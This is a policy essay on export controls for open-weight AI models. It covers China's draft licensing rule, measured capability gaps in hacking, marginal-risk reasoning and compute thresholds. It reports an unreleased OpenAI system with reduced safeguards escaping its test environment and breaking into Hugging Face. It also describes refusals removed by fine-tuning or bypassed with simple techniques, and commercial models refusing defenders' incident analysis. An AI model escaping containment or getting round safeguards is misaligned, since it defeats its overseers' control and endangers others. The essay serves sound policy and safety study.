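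The bargaining reading is about what Beijing could do later. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？*, a Hong Kong commentary sympathetic to the policy, describes the controls as bargaining chips to match American restrictions on semiconductors. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the flow of models, but is not doing so. Colville points to April 2025, when the ministry disrupted global rare earth supplies by processing ordinary licences slowly. An automatic licence is supposed to prevent such delays, but the ministry would write the licensing procedure and could change it. The promise of extra help for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization also suggests that access might come to depend on a country's relations with Beijing. The ministry calls the revision routine and denies that it targets any country.

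The evidence so far suggests that the model entry is mainly meant to protect intellectual property, though Beijing has presumably noticed that it also provides leverage. That leverage would be weaker for open-weight models than for rare earths, because China could withhold only the next model. Withholding it would do more harm the further it was ahead of the models already public.

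## Should open-weight models be exempt at all?

The American rule of January 2025 exempted every published model. China's draft would exempt weights that are already public but require a licence, even if only an automatic one, for a first release. The arguments for exemption support China's distinction better than a blanket exemption. There is almost no case for controlling weights that people abroad can already download. The case for controlling a first release depends on how much the model adds to what they already have. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight models of 2026 added a good deal.

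### Weights that are already public

Anyone can download GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.ai published in August 2026. If the United States required a licence to send those weights from Texas to Chile, the customer in Chile would get them from somewhere else. The rule would delay law-abiding American exporters and raise their costs without keeping the model from anyone. This futility argument is close to conclusive for published weights. It holds for dangerous models as well as harmless ones, because it depends on whether the law can restrict access.

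That argument does not apply to a first release. Until then, the developer holds the only copies, unless somebody steals them, and can delay publication. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) records that OpenAI waited 264 days between announcing and publishing the largest version of its early model GPT-2, and that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after opening the model to customers. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. A government with authority over the developer could order a longer delay or refuse permission.

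Foreign availability is the argument that a control achieves nothing if customers can get something comparable from a source outside its reach. Unlike the futility argument, it can apply to weights that have never left the developer's servers. In June, Uren (2026) made this argument about Anthropic's restricted Mythos models in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, claiming that freely available models had closed the gap. He was about two months early, because the best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, was roughly as good at hacking as a closed model from February, and Anthropic had shown a much stronger model in April. GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model to come near the April model.

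### How far do open-weight models trail closed ones?

Researchers usually measure the gap by finding when a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did this for hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. Its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), assessed GLM-5.2 in the same month, and The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* gives the American estimate for that model's successor. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index that Epoch AI builds from many cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates the gap in general abilities, as does the engineer Sebastian Raschka, who used a fixed version of an index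 from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| US estimate in The Straits Times | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
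| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | Average since January | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

The two estimates for GLM-5.3 differ by two to three months because the testers used different tasks, so none of these figures is precise. The gap also changes from day to day. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no stronger open-weight model had appeared. On cyber skills, UK AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so by its tests open-weight models were catching up.

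A lag in months does not show what a model can do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the July test described in the first section, gives better evidence of that. Its 41 hacking tasks came from ExploitBench, a set of real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The benchmark gives credit for each stage of an attack, from triggering a crash to running code of the attacker's choice, so Kimi K3 could score 32 percent without ever reaching the last stage. The best closed models reached that stage on about 20 tasks.

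On the test's simulated company network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. A human expert would need around 20 hours to take over all of the network's roughly 20 computers. Kimi K3 took over the whole network once, but there were no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. That takeover is evidence that it could threaten small, badly protected organisations, but only weak evidence that it could threaten a well-run bank.

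That assessment was out of date within weeks. Anthropic ran GLM-5.3 through ExploitBench 410 times, and the model built a complete working exploit in 50 of those runs (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders since April, built 56. The two sets of tests used different set-ups, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, an open-weight model had gone from no complete exploits to about as many as a model its developer had considered too dangerous for general release.

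GLM-5.3 was still well behind the newest closed models. According to The Straits Times, the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a different test.

Also, someone who can download a model may not have the hardware to run it. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla figures in which the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top-scoring model in the table, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below it. A foreign intelligence service can afford the hardware, but a lone criminal would have to rent it or use a weaker model.

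These figures make foreign availability a good argument for exempting most open releases from US controls. By Raschka's count, Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind the best closed model when it came out. Requiring a US licence for a model weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro would not keep that level of capability from anyone. But if an American company wanted to publish the weights of its best closed model, these estimates suggest that refusing a licence could keep that capability out of general circulation for several months.

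The foreign-availability argument is weakest for China's government, which now proposes to license first releases. Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models, so if Beijing blocked the release of the strongest Chinese model, foreign users would have to use an older or weaker one.

### Would restriction hand users to rivals?

Companies and officials who favour exemption often add that if one country restricts its open-weight models, foreign users will turn to another's. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* cites figures for the model marketplace OpenRouter that show demand for Chinese models, whose share of companies' use there rose from 4.5 percent in early 2025 to 63 percent in the first week of July 2026. The analysts it summarises think that open-weight models became good enough for most practical work between April and July 2026, and that after that point price matters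 more to buyers than a few months' lag.

But this shift happened without any American control on open weights. It happened because the leading American companies mostly sell access to closed models, while Chinese companies publish their weights. Meta, once the main American exception, released its newer Muse Spark as a closed model. An exemption allows a company to publish weights but does not give it a reason to. OpenRouter also attracts price-conscious developers, and its traffic is a poor guide to revenue. Tom's Hardware reports that closed providers took 96 percent of the revenue from models there between May and September 2025.

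The argument is stronger when it is used to predict the effects of a new restriction. A licence requirement would discourage the few American companies that still publish weights, and their users could switch to a Chinese model the same day. The same reasoning applies to China only if developers elsewhere publish models as good as China's.

### Research, defence and small firms

Open weights have uses that an API cannot match. UK AISI notes that users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a task, and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw. Some safety research, including the institute's own, needs direct access to the weights. Open-weight models can also be cheap to run. At advertised prices, one full run on the institute's simulated network cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

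The best-documented case of defensive use comes from July 2026, when an AI agent broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Commey recounts that the company's staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker using commercial models through APIs, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished the analysis without showing the stolen credentials to any outside company.

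The attacker in that case was a closed model. OpenAI had been testing an unreleased system with reduced safeguards, and the system escaped the test environment. Woodward and Rogoyski use the incident to argue that much of the near-term risk comes from how companies contain and deploy their models, which a rule about publication does not address.

The Hugging Face case shows that defenders need some model that will not refuse them, but not that the public needs the same model. For incident response, Commey suggests either a vetted model kept privately inside an organisation's own network or an emergency mode in which a closed provider lifts its refusals for identified responders. Hugging Face also got by with GLM-5.2, which was already some months behind the strongest models. A licensing rule that restricted only the very strongest releases would still leave defenders, researchers and small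 firms everything below them, including nearly all the models that small firms can afford to run.

### The case against exemption

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer monitor, correct or withdraw it. UK AISI concludes that publishing the weights of a highly cyber-capable model creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

The usual reply is that publishing research papers and ordinary software is irreversible too, and society accepts it. That is true, so the case for restricting a particular model depends on how much harm it could do. Irreversibility justifies more caution when a mistake would be serious, but it is a weak reason to restrict a harmless model.

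Safeguards inside a published model are also weak. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this with a little more training. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers made an altered version of GLM-5.3 that refused far less and still did most of its ordinary work as before. Often an attacker doesn't need to alter the model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the original model's refusals in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

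Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but others have found much the same. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop UK AISI and CAISI from testing its hacking skills. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

One reply is that closed models have the same weakness if their developers let customers fine-tune them. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a 2026 paper by Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites an experiment in which researchers broke the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. But a provider can screen fine-tuning data or stop offering fine-tuning. The other reply, from Commey, is that removable safeguards still deter casual users. This is plausible,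 though a safeguard that can be removed with simple techniques will not deter many of them.

The question of exempting open-weight models is more serious because they can produce exploits cheaply. In one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known browser flaws into a working attack with 20 minutes of human attention and about $20 of computing. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 per attack, before users had received the update.

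Another objection is that the exemption is inconsistent. Under the January 2025 rule, officials would normally have refused to let a Polish hospital company receive a controlled model's weights. But if the developer had posted the same weights online, both the company and a Chinese or Russian intelligence service could have downloaded them without a licence.

Defenders of the exemption answer that publication allows outside scrutiny and research, among other public benefits that a private sale does not bring, and that free speech may limit the government's power to restrict it. These are good reasons to treat publication differently, but neither makes it less risky than a sale. If officials think a model is too dangerous to sell to a Polish hospital, they cannot justify exempting its publication on security grounds. They have to show that the benefits of openness outweigh the added danger,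 or that the danger already exists.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the extra danger that a model's release creates beyond what people could do without it. Commey traces the idea to a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, who argued that one must judge an open model against its substitutes. If a model gives instructions that people can find in any library, its marginal risk is small, however alarming the instructions look.

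The idea became official policy in July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. President Biden had ordered the report the previous October. The agency compared open-weight models with closed models and with existing technology such as web search, and asked what benefits and risks publishing the weights added. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being, but collect evidence, test it against agreed indicators of risk, and act if the danger grew. BIS reached a similar conclusion six months later.

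The gap between open and closed models has not changed much since then. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model of July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was 71 days behind when it came out, about as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro was in November 2026. But a model two or three months behind the best can now do more. In 2024, people weren't worried that Llama would build working browser exploits by itself. The evidence NTIA wanted now exists, at least for hacking, because two governments test the leading open-weight models and publish the results. There is much less evidence on biological weapons, and UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests.

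How much ability the release of GLM-5.3 added depends on which model it is compared with. It added a lot compared with GLM-5.2, which had failed completely on some of the exploit tasks that GLM-5.3 could partly solve. It added very little compared with Mythos Preview, but that model was available only to selected defenders. For an attacker without access to Mythos Preview, the right comparison is with GLM-5.2.

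Judging each release against the last one can also let a large risk build up in small steps. GLM-5.2 completed 11 steps of the simulated attack and Kimi K3 completed 17. A reviewer could approve a dozen such improvements, each as modest, and by the end anyone could download a model that finishes the attack every time. But blocking Kimi K3 would not have withdrawn GLM-5.2, so a government deciding about a single release is right to compare it with what is already public. The build-up is a fair objection only where the same government could also have stopped the earlier releases, which at present means China.

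### A model of who gets delayed

Commey puts these arguments into a mathematical model of a developer deciding how to release a dual-use AI system. The developer can keep the system behind an API, give it to selected defenders first and publish it later, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with hardly any. The model adds up the benefits and harms to society as a whole over time.

Three groups might use the system. Sophisticated adversaries, such as foreign intelligence services, can look for a substitute by stealing weights, training on another model's answers, or using a foreign release. Ordinary defenders, such as hospitals and volunteer software maintainers, can also look for substitutes but may be slower. Opportunists, who have few skills and little money, mostly benefit from whatever is free and easy to get.

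Under restriction, each of the first two groups finds an adequate substitute at a random time. Commey assumes a constant chance of success at every moment, with rate λ, so the average wait is 1/λ years. Publication ends the wait for everyone. After *t* years, the expected ability that publication has added for a group is

$$\Delta C = q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

where *q* is how useful the system is to that group and the rest is the chance that it would still have had no substitute.

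In Commey's baseline, adversaries (λ = 0.95, *q* = 1.10) wait just over a year on average for a substitute, and defenders (λ = 0.70, *q* = 0.95) wait about 17 months. After one year, publication has added 0.43 units of ability for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. Defenders gain more, even though adversaries get more out of the system, because adversaries were more likely to have found a substitute by then. If defenders found substitutes faster than adversaries, publication would mainly help adversaries. Opportunists gain almost the full value of the system in either case, because they would hardly ever have found a substitute.

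Restricting a model gives adversaries an advantage in access if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Even then, restriction may be the better choice, because the risk of misuse by opportunists or of an irreversible loss can outweigh that advantage. The foreign-availability argument concerns the extreme case, in which an adversary already has an equivalent model. Restriction then takes nothing from that adversary and may deprive defenders of a tool, so only preventing other misuse or lasting losses can justify it.

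Commey also calculates when a head start for defenders is worth having. If defenders who get the model early need time to put protections in place, at rate μ, the chance that they finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release at time τ is

$$P = \frac{\mu}{\mu + \lambda_S}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu + \lambda_S)\tau}\right)$$

With the baseline values, μ = 2.5 and λ_S = 0.95 for adversaries, a one-year head start works about 70 percent of the time and a two-week one about 9 percent. Z.ai waited two weeks, and China usually takes about that long to process automatic licences for imported goods. A two-week delay is long enough to check the model but gives defenders little time to prepare, and the Chinese draft does not require the developer to give them the model early.

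At the baseline the best policy is a head start of 1.72 years followed by publication with safeguards. Immediate publication with safeguards comes a close second, API access third, and publication without safeguards last. Commey then varied 13 of the assumptions across 2,048 combinations:

- Publication with safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent of them.
- A head start for defenders came out best in 31.3 percent.
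- API access came out best in 18.3 percent.
- Publication with hardly any safeguards came out best in 6.8 percent.

These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, API access came out best in 32.3 percent of cases. It came out best in 2.5 percent of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2 percent of those with the most. The assumed benefits of openness and the risk that a closed provider fails matter at least as much as how fast adversaries find substitutes. Nobody has measured most of these quantities, and benchmark scores are poor proxies for them. The model is mainly useful for identifying what a government would have to know before claiming that a restriction gains time.

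It also assumes that access is all or nothing and that the two groups find substitutes independently. But a single release, such as GLM-5.3, gives adversaries and defenders a substitute on the same day, so any difference in how fast they find one matters less and the behaviour of opportunists matters more.

### The open-weight paradox

Gomes opposes restriction for a different reason. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that restricting open weights without offering a supervised alternative moves the risk to places where governments can see less of it. Users would turn to unofficial copies, foreign cloud services, or suppliers outside Western rules. Poorer countries would lose most, because few have the chips to train their own models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. A published model gives countries without those chips something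 to adapt.

The evidence for displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or knew that their staff used forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but neither involves a restriction on open weights, which no government had tried when he wrote. Evasion also doesn't make a control worthless, since smuggling costs money and people who settle for a weaker substitute get less capability.

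Gomes would put the controls in the hardware. Future AI chips would keep signed records of large training runs and check in regularly with an authority, under international supervision modelled on nuclear inspections. He admits that existing chips would stay outside the system for years and that governments might abuse such powers. His proposal would tie the most capable models to approved machines and prevent unauthorised copying. Models that people cannot copy freely are no longer open-weight in the ordinary sense, so his alternative would also restrict their publication, a problem he does not resolve.

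He accepts that export controls can reduce real risks where capabilities are extreme, so his claim is narrower than his title suggests. He argues that restriction works better if people have a legitimate way to get what they need, and most defenders of a licence for the strongest first releases could agree with that.

### Where governments and companies stand

Neither the US nor the Chinese government wants to stop open release in general. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models, and China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of the same month calls for cross-border open-source communities, as Commey describes. The US became less comfortable with its position a year later, when the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. Within a week of Kimi K3's launch, according to @IT, the White House accused Chinese companies of illicitly training on the outputs of American models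 and hinted at sanctions or a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models. Such a ban would restrict domestic use, so it would not be an export control, and the models would remain available everywhere else.

American industry objected at once. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted a letter against restrictions on open models, and by the end of that week 235 companies had signed it, including Microsoft, IBM and France's Mistral. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign at first, but Google and OpenAI did the next day.

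Anthropic has long argued that open-weight models lack adequate protection against misuse, and it favours rules that get stricter as models become more capable. But Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help defenders. Z.ai's co-founder Jie Tang argues instead that developers should open the most advanced capabilities as widely as possible, although his company's two-week delay suggests that it sees some limit. OpenAI sells closed models and releases the weights of weaker ones. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, it fine-tuned the model for harmful purposes to test how dangerous others could make it.

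These positions follow commercial interests fairly closely. Nvidia sells more chips if more people run their own models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Mozilla campaigns for open-weight models. Its report puts them about four months behind closed models, and its technology chief has called the report partly advocacy. The British and American testing bodies have no product to sell, and their results support neither side entirely. They found that open-weight models are still behind, but that the gap in hacking skills was only a few months and the safeguards did little to stop the testers.

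## How can a rule tell which models are too weak to control?

A rule that exempts weak models needs a measure of weakness that companies can apply and officials can check. The rule fails if it exempts a model that would give an adversary something it doesn't already have, or requires a licence for one that would not. Training compute is the most common measure, but it is now a rough guide at best. Tests of particular dangerous abilities measure what a government wants to know much more directly, but they require specialists, time and access to the model.

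| Yardstick | What it measures | Who can check it | How it dates | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to produce the weights | The developer and its cloud provider; outsiders can only estimate | Within a year or two, as algorithms improve | Exempts efficient models, controls wasteful ones |
| Parameter count | Number of weights | Anyone who has the file | Within a year or two, as small models improve | Exempts small models with long training, controls large but mediocre ones |
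| Benchmark scores | Share of set tasks that the model solves | Anyone who can use the model | Often within a year | Overrates models that developers have tuned to the tests |
| Leaderboard rank | Position among rival models | Anyone who can read the list | With every new release | Always controls the same number of models, however weak or dangerous |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Success at, say, breaking into a network | Specialists with access to the model | Slowly, since the harm stays the same | Misses abilities that testers do not look for or fail to bring out |
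| Comparison with the best published model | Whether the model adds to what is public | Anyone who can run the same tests on both | Keeps itself up to date | Cannot separate close rivals; an average hides particular strengths |

### Compute and ability

BIS defended its 10^26 threshold in 2025 by citing a consensus that, for a given architecture, more compute goes with better performance. But a threshold applies to models with different architectures, training data and release dates, and across those models compute is much less closely related to performance.

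Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute next to scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. These eight models come from its mid-2026 data:

| Model | Release | Weights | Training operations | Score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.1 | 144.7–153.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | 147.3–156.3 |
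| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Closed | 3.3 × 10^25 | 141.8 | 139.3–147.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed | 1.5 × 10^25 | 144.2 | 140.5–159.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | Open | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.7 | 146.9–156.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.4 | 145.5–154.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.6 | 135.5–146.6 |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025 version) | July 2025 | Open | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.0 | 141.9–151.9 |

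A threshold of 10^26 would control only Grok 4 and exempt three models with higher scores. Lowering it to 10^25 would also cover GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max, but it would miss DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5, which score higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max. The ranges overlap, and Epoch AI marks the compute figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max as speculative, so a difference of two or three points means little. But Kimi K2.5 reached roughly the same score as Grok 4 with about 1/86 of the compute, and no plausible error in the estimates would account for a gap that large.

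The strongest Chinese models also show that training compute is an imperfect measure of capability. ChinaTalk estimated that even the largest Chinese training runs reached only a fifth of the 10^26-operation threshold, but *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that Kimi K3 finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks in July 2026.

### Why the relationship is loose

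One reason is the mixture-of-experts design, because only the weights active for each token count towards training compute. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a model with 1 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for any one token, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13), or about 3 × 10^24 operations. If every weight had been active for every token, the total would have been 9.3 × 10^25, almost at the threshold. The design gives a developer many of the benefits of a very large model with about a thirtieth of the compute.

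Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations today, twice the American line. A developer could reach it with fewer than 10^26 operations after about eight months at the slow rate, or about two months at the fast rate. To keep controlling that ability, a government would have to keep lowering its line, but it could hardly publish a schedule in advance because the estimates are so far apart.

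Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The first model it estimated to exceed 10^26 operations was Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after BIS published its rule. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch AI expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, when many of them will be ordinary products. A fixed compute threshold will therefore cover more harmless models over time, while also missing more dangerous ones. Raising the threshold would exempt some of the harmless models, but it would also let more dangerous ones through.

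Training after the main run also makes a model more capable. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the main run's compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). BIS counted that compute towards the total, but adding 1 percent to Heron's original 6 × 10^25 operations raises it only to 6.06 × 10^25.

The gain in ability can be far larger. In its 2025 report *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek described training a base model further by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. This training was heavier than ordinary fine-tuning, but the final compute total was still small. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the finished DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations, and guesses that o1, the OpenAI model that R1 approached on some benchmarks, took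 ten times as many.

A model can also compute for longer when it answers. DeepSeek had the same experimental model answer each AIME question 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised the score from 71 to 86.7 percent without any change to the weights. At two operations per active weight and token, 64 answers of 10,000 tokens each from a model with 32 billion active weights come to

$$2 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times 64 \times 10^{4} \approx 4 \times 10^{16}$$

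operations. That is about a seventy-millionth of what it took to train Kimi K2, and a training threshold counts none of it.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a review of existing compute thresholds, found that none attaches obligations to the computation a model uses to answer. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) explains that lawmakers wrote these rules when progress came mainly from larger training runs. He thought the gains from larger runs might be running out. Training budgets have kept growing since, so his forecast looks too strong, but his point about the rules holds as long as some progress comes from elsewhere.

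Kimi K3's training budget may understate what the model can do, because Moonshot may have made up for a smaller budget with longer answers. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, called it a very good model but "very token hungry", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs to question their compute advantage*. In one set of tests, it cost an average of $0.94 per task, close to the $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

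*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a measure that counts both, a weighted sum of logarithms:

$$S = a \log_{10} C_{\text{training}} + b \log_{10} C_{\text{answering}}$$

If training and answering computation were weighted equally, ten times more computation for answering would count as much as ten times more for training. The paper calls the measure imperfect. It is especially awkward for export controls because training compute is fixed for a given set of weights, but whoever receives them decides how much computation the model uses to answer. A regulator would have to assume a budget for that computation, even though a hospital and an intelligence service would have different budgets.

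Thresholds also ignore the experiments that make an efficient final run possible. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute, 12.3 percent of Z.ai's and 22.6 percent of MiniMax's. A company that uses a lot of compute to find a better training method can end up with a stronger model and a lower official compute total.

### Who can check a compute figure?

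A developer knows how many chips it used to train a model and for how long, but outsiders have to estimate the training compute. Epoch AI does this by multiplying model size by the amount of training data, or by using the number of chips and the training time. If the developer has disclosed too little for either method, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores.

Epoch AI tested the backwards method on models whose compute it already knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 operations, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. The method does not work for models that reason at length before answering, because their scores partly reflect the computation they use to answer.

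In mid-2025 Epoch AI counted 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations and another 22 that it could not confidently place below that level. It guessed that Claude Opus 4 used 1.5 × 10^26 operations, with a plausible range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so nobody outside Anthropic could tell which side of the American threshold the model was on. The problem has since grown. Epoch AI's mid-2026 data include no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or GLM-5.2, which all score higher than GPT-5.

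A regulator with legal power over the developer can demand records from it or from the cloud company that supplied the chips. This works for domestic developers but much less well for foreign ones.

### Counting weights

Parameter count is the easiest figure to verify, since anyone with the model file can count the parameters, but it can mislead about capability. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has about 1 trillion parameters and took three times the compute of its Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion. Their scores in the table above are nearly the same. The smaller model reasons before it answers, while the larger one, as tested, does not.

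Size is becoming a worse guide to capability as developers train small models for longer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the ratio of training data to active weights in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. It also found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. A rule that exempts all small models would therefore exempt models as capable as last year's best, which makes sense only if models that capable are harmless or already public.

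A size test like the one in China's draft is useful mainly as a supplement to a compute threshold. It would have caught Kimi K3 but not Kimi K2.5.

### Benchmarks and rankings

Benchmark scores measure what a model does rather than what went into it, so they reflect gains from clever training methods. But the result depends on which benchmarks the regulator picks. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek-R1 with several small models trained on its output, the smallest of which has 1.5 billion weights. On MATH, a set of competition problems, that model scored 83.9 percent against 97.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 33.8 percent against 71.5 percent. A regulator would therefore think the two models much closer in ability when relying on MATH than when relying on GPQA.

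Developers can also tune models to well-known tests. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* argues that the model performs worse in practice than its benchmark results suggest, and about as well as one would expect from a Chinese model of its size.

A control threshold based on a fixed benchmark score quickly becomes outdated. On Epoch AI's furniture assembly benchmark, which tests visual and spatial reasoning, the top score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. If a regulator had set the threshold at 50 percent to identify exceptional models, ordinary models would have met it within the year.

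A ranking avoids that problem because it compares models with one another, but it doesn't measure danger. A top-ten test always covers ten models, even if all ten are harmless or the eleventh is dangerous too. ChinaTalk points out that the organisations that rank models often disagree, and that the Chinese draft might cover a model that ranks in the top ten on just one narrow dimension.

Even one organisation's ranking can shift without any change to the models. In the data behind Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of the gap between open and closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4. A few weeks later, Epoch AI had revised Gemini's score to 155.1, which put it behind all four. If a licence requirement depended on a model's rank, an exporter could become subject to control, or exempt, because the organisation had recalculated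 its scores.

### Small specialised models

General measures work worst for a model that is very good at one dangerous thing. Epoch AI searched for biology models trained with more than 10^25 operations in 2025 and found none. One of the largest, Evo 2 from the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from many species instead of on text. It has 40 billion weights, so by the rule of thumb its training took 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12), or 2.2 × 10^24, operations. That is about 2 percent of the American threshold. Evo 2 also has only a fiftieth of the weights that the Chinese draft would require, and it would do badly on any index of coding and mathematics.

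Evo models can nevertheless design working viruses. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues adapted them to one family of viruses that infect bacteria. They made about 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced viruses that could infect and kill *E. coli*. These viruses cannot infect people, and Evo's developers had left viruses of humans, animals and plants out of the training data. The experiment shows that a model far below every general threshold can do something one would not predict from GPT-5's score, though it does not show that anyone could design a human pathogen this way.

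President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 and since revoked, tried to deal with this by setting a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. This was a thousandth of its general threshold, and Evo 2 exceeds it about twentyfold. A lower threshold helps with large biology models, but some dangerous tools need hardly any compute. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues reversed a setting in their company's drug-design software so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, on the company's server, it generated 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of these molecules, and making them is a large part of the difficulty. But no compute threshold proposed so far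 would have applied to the software.

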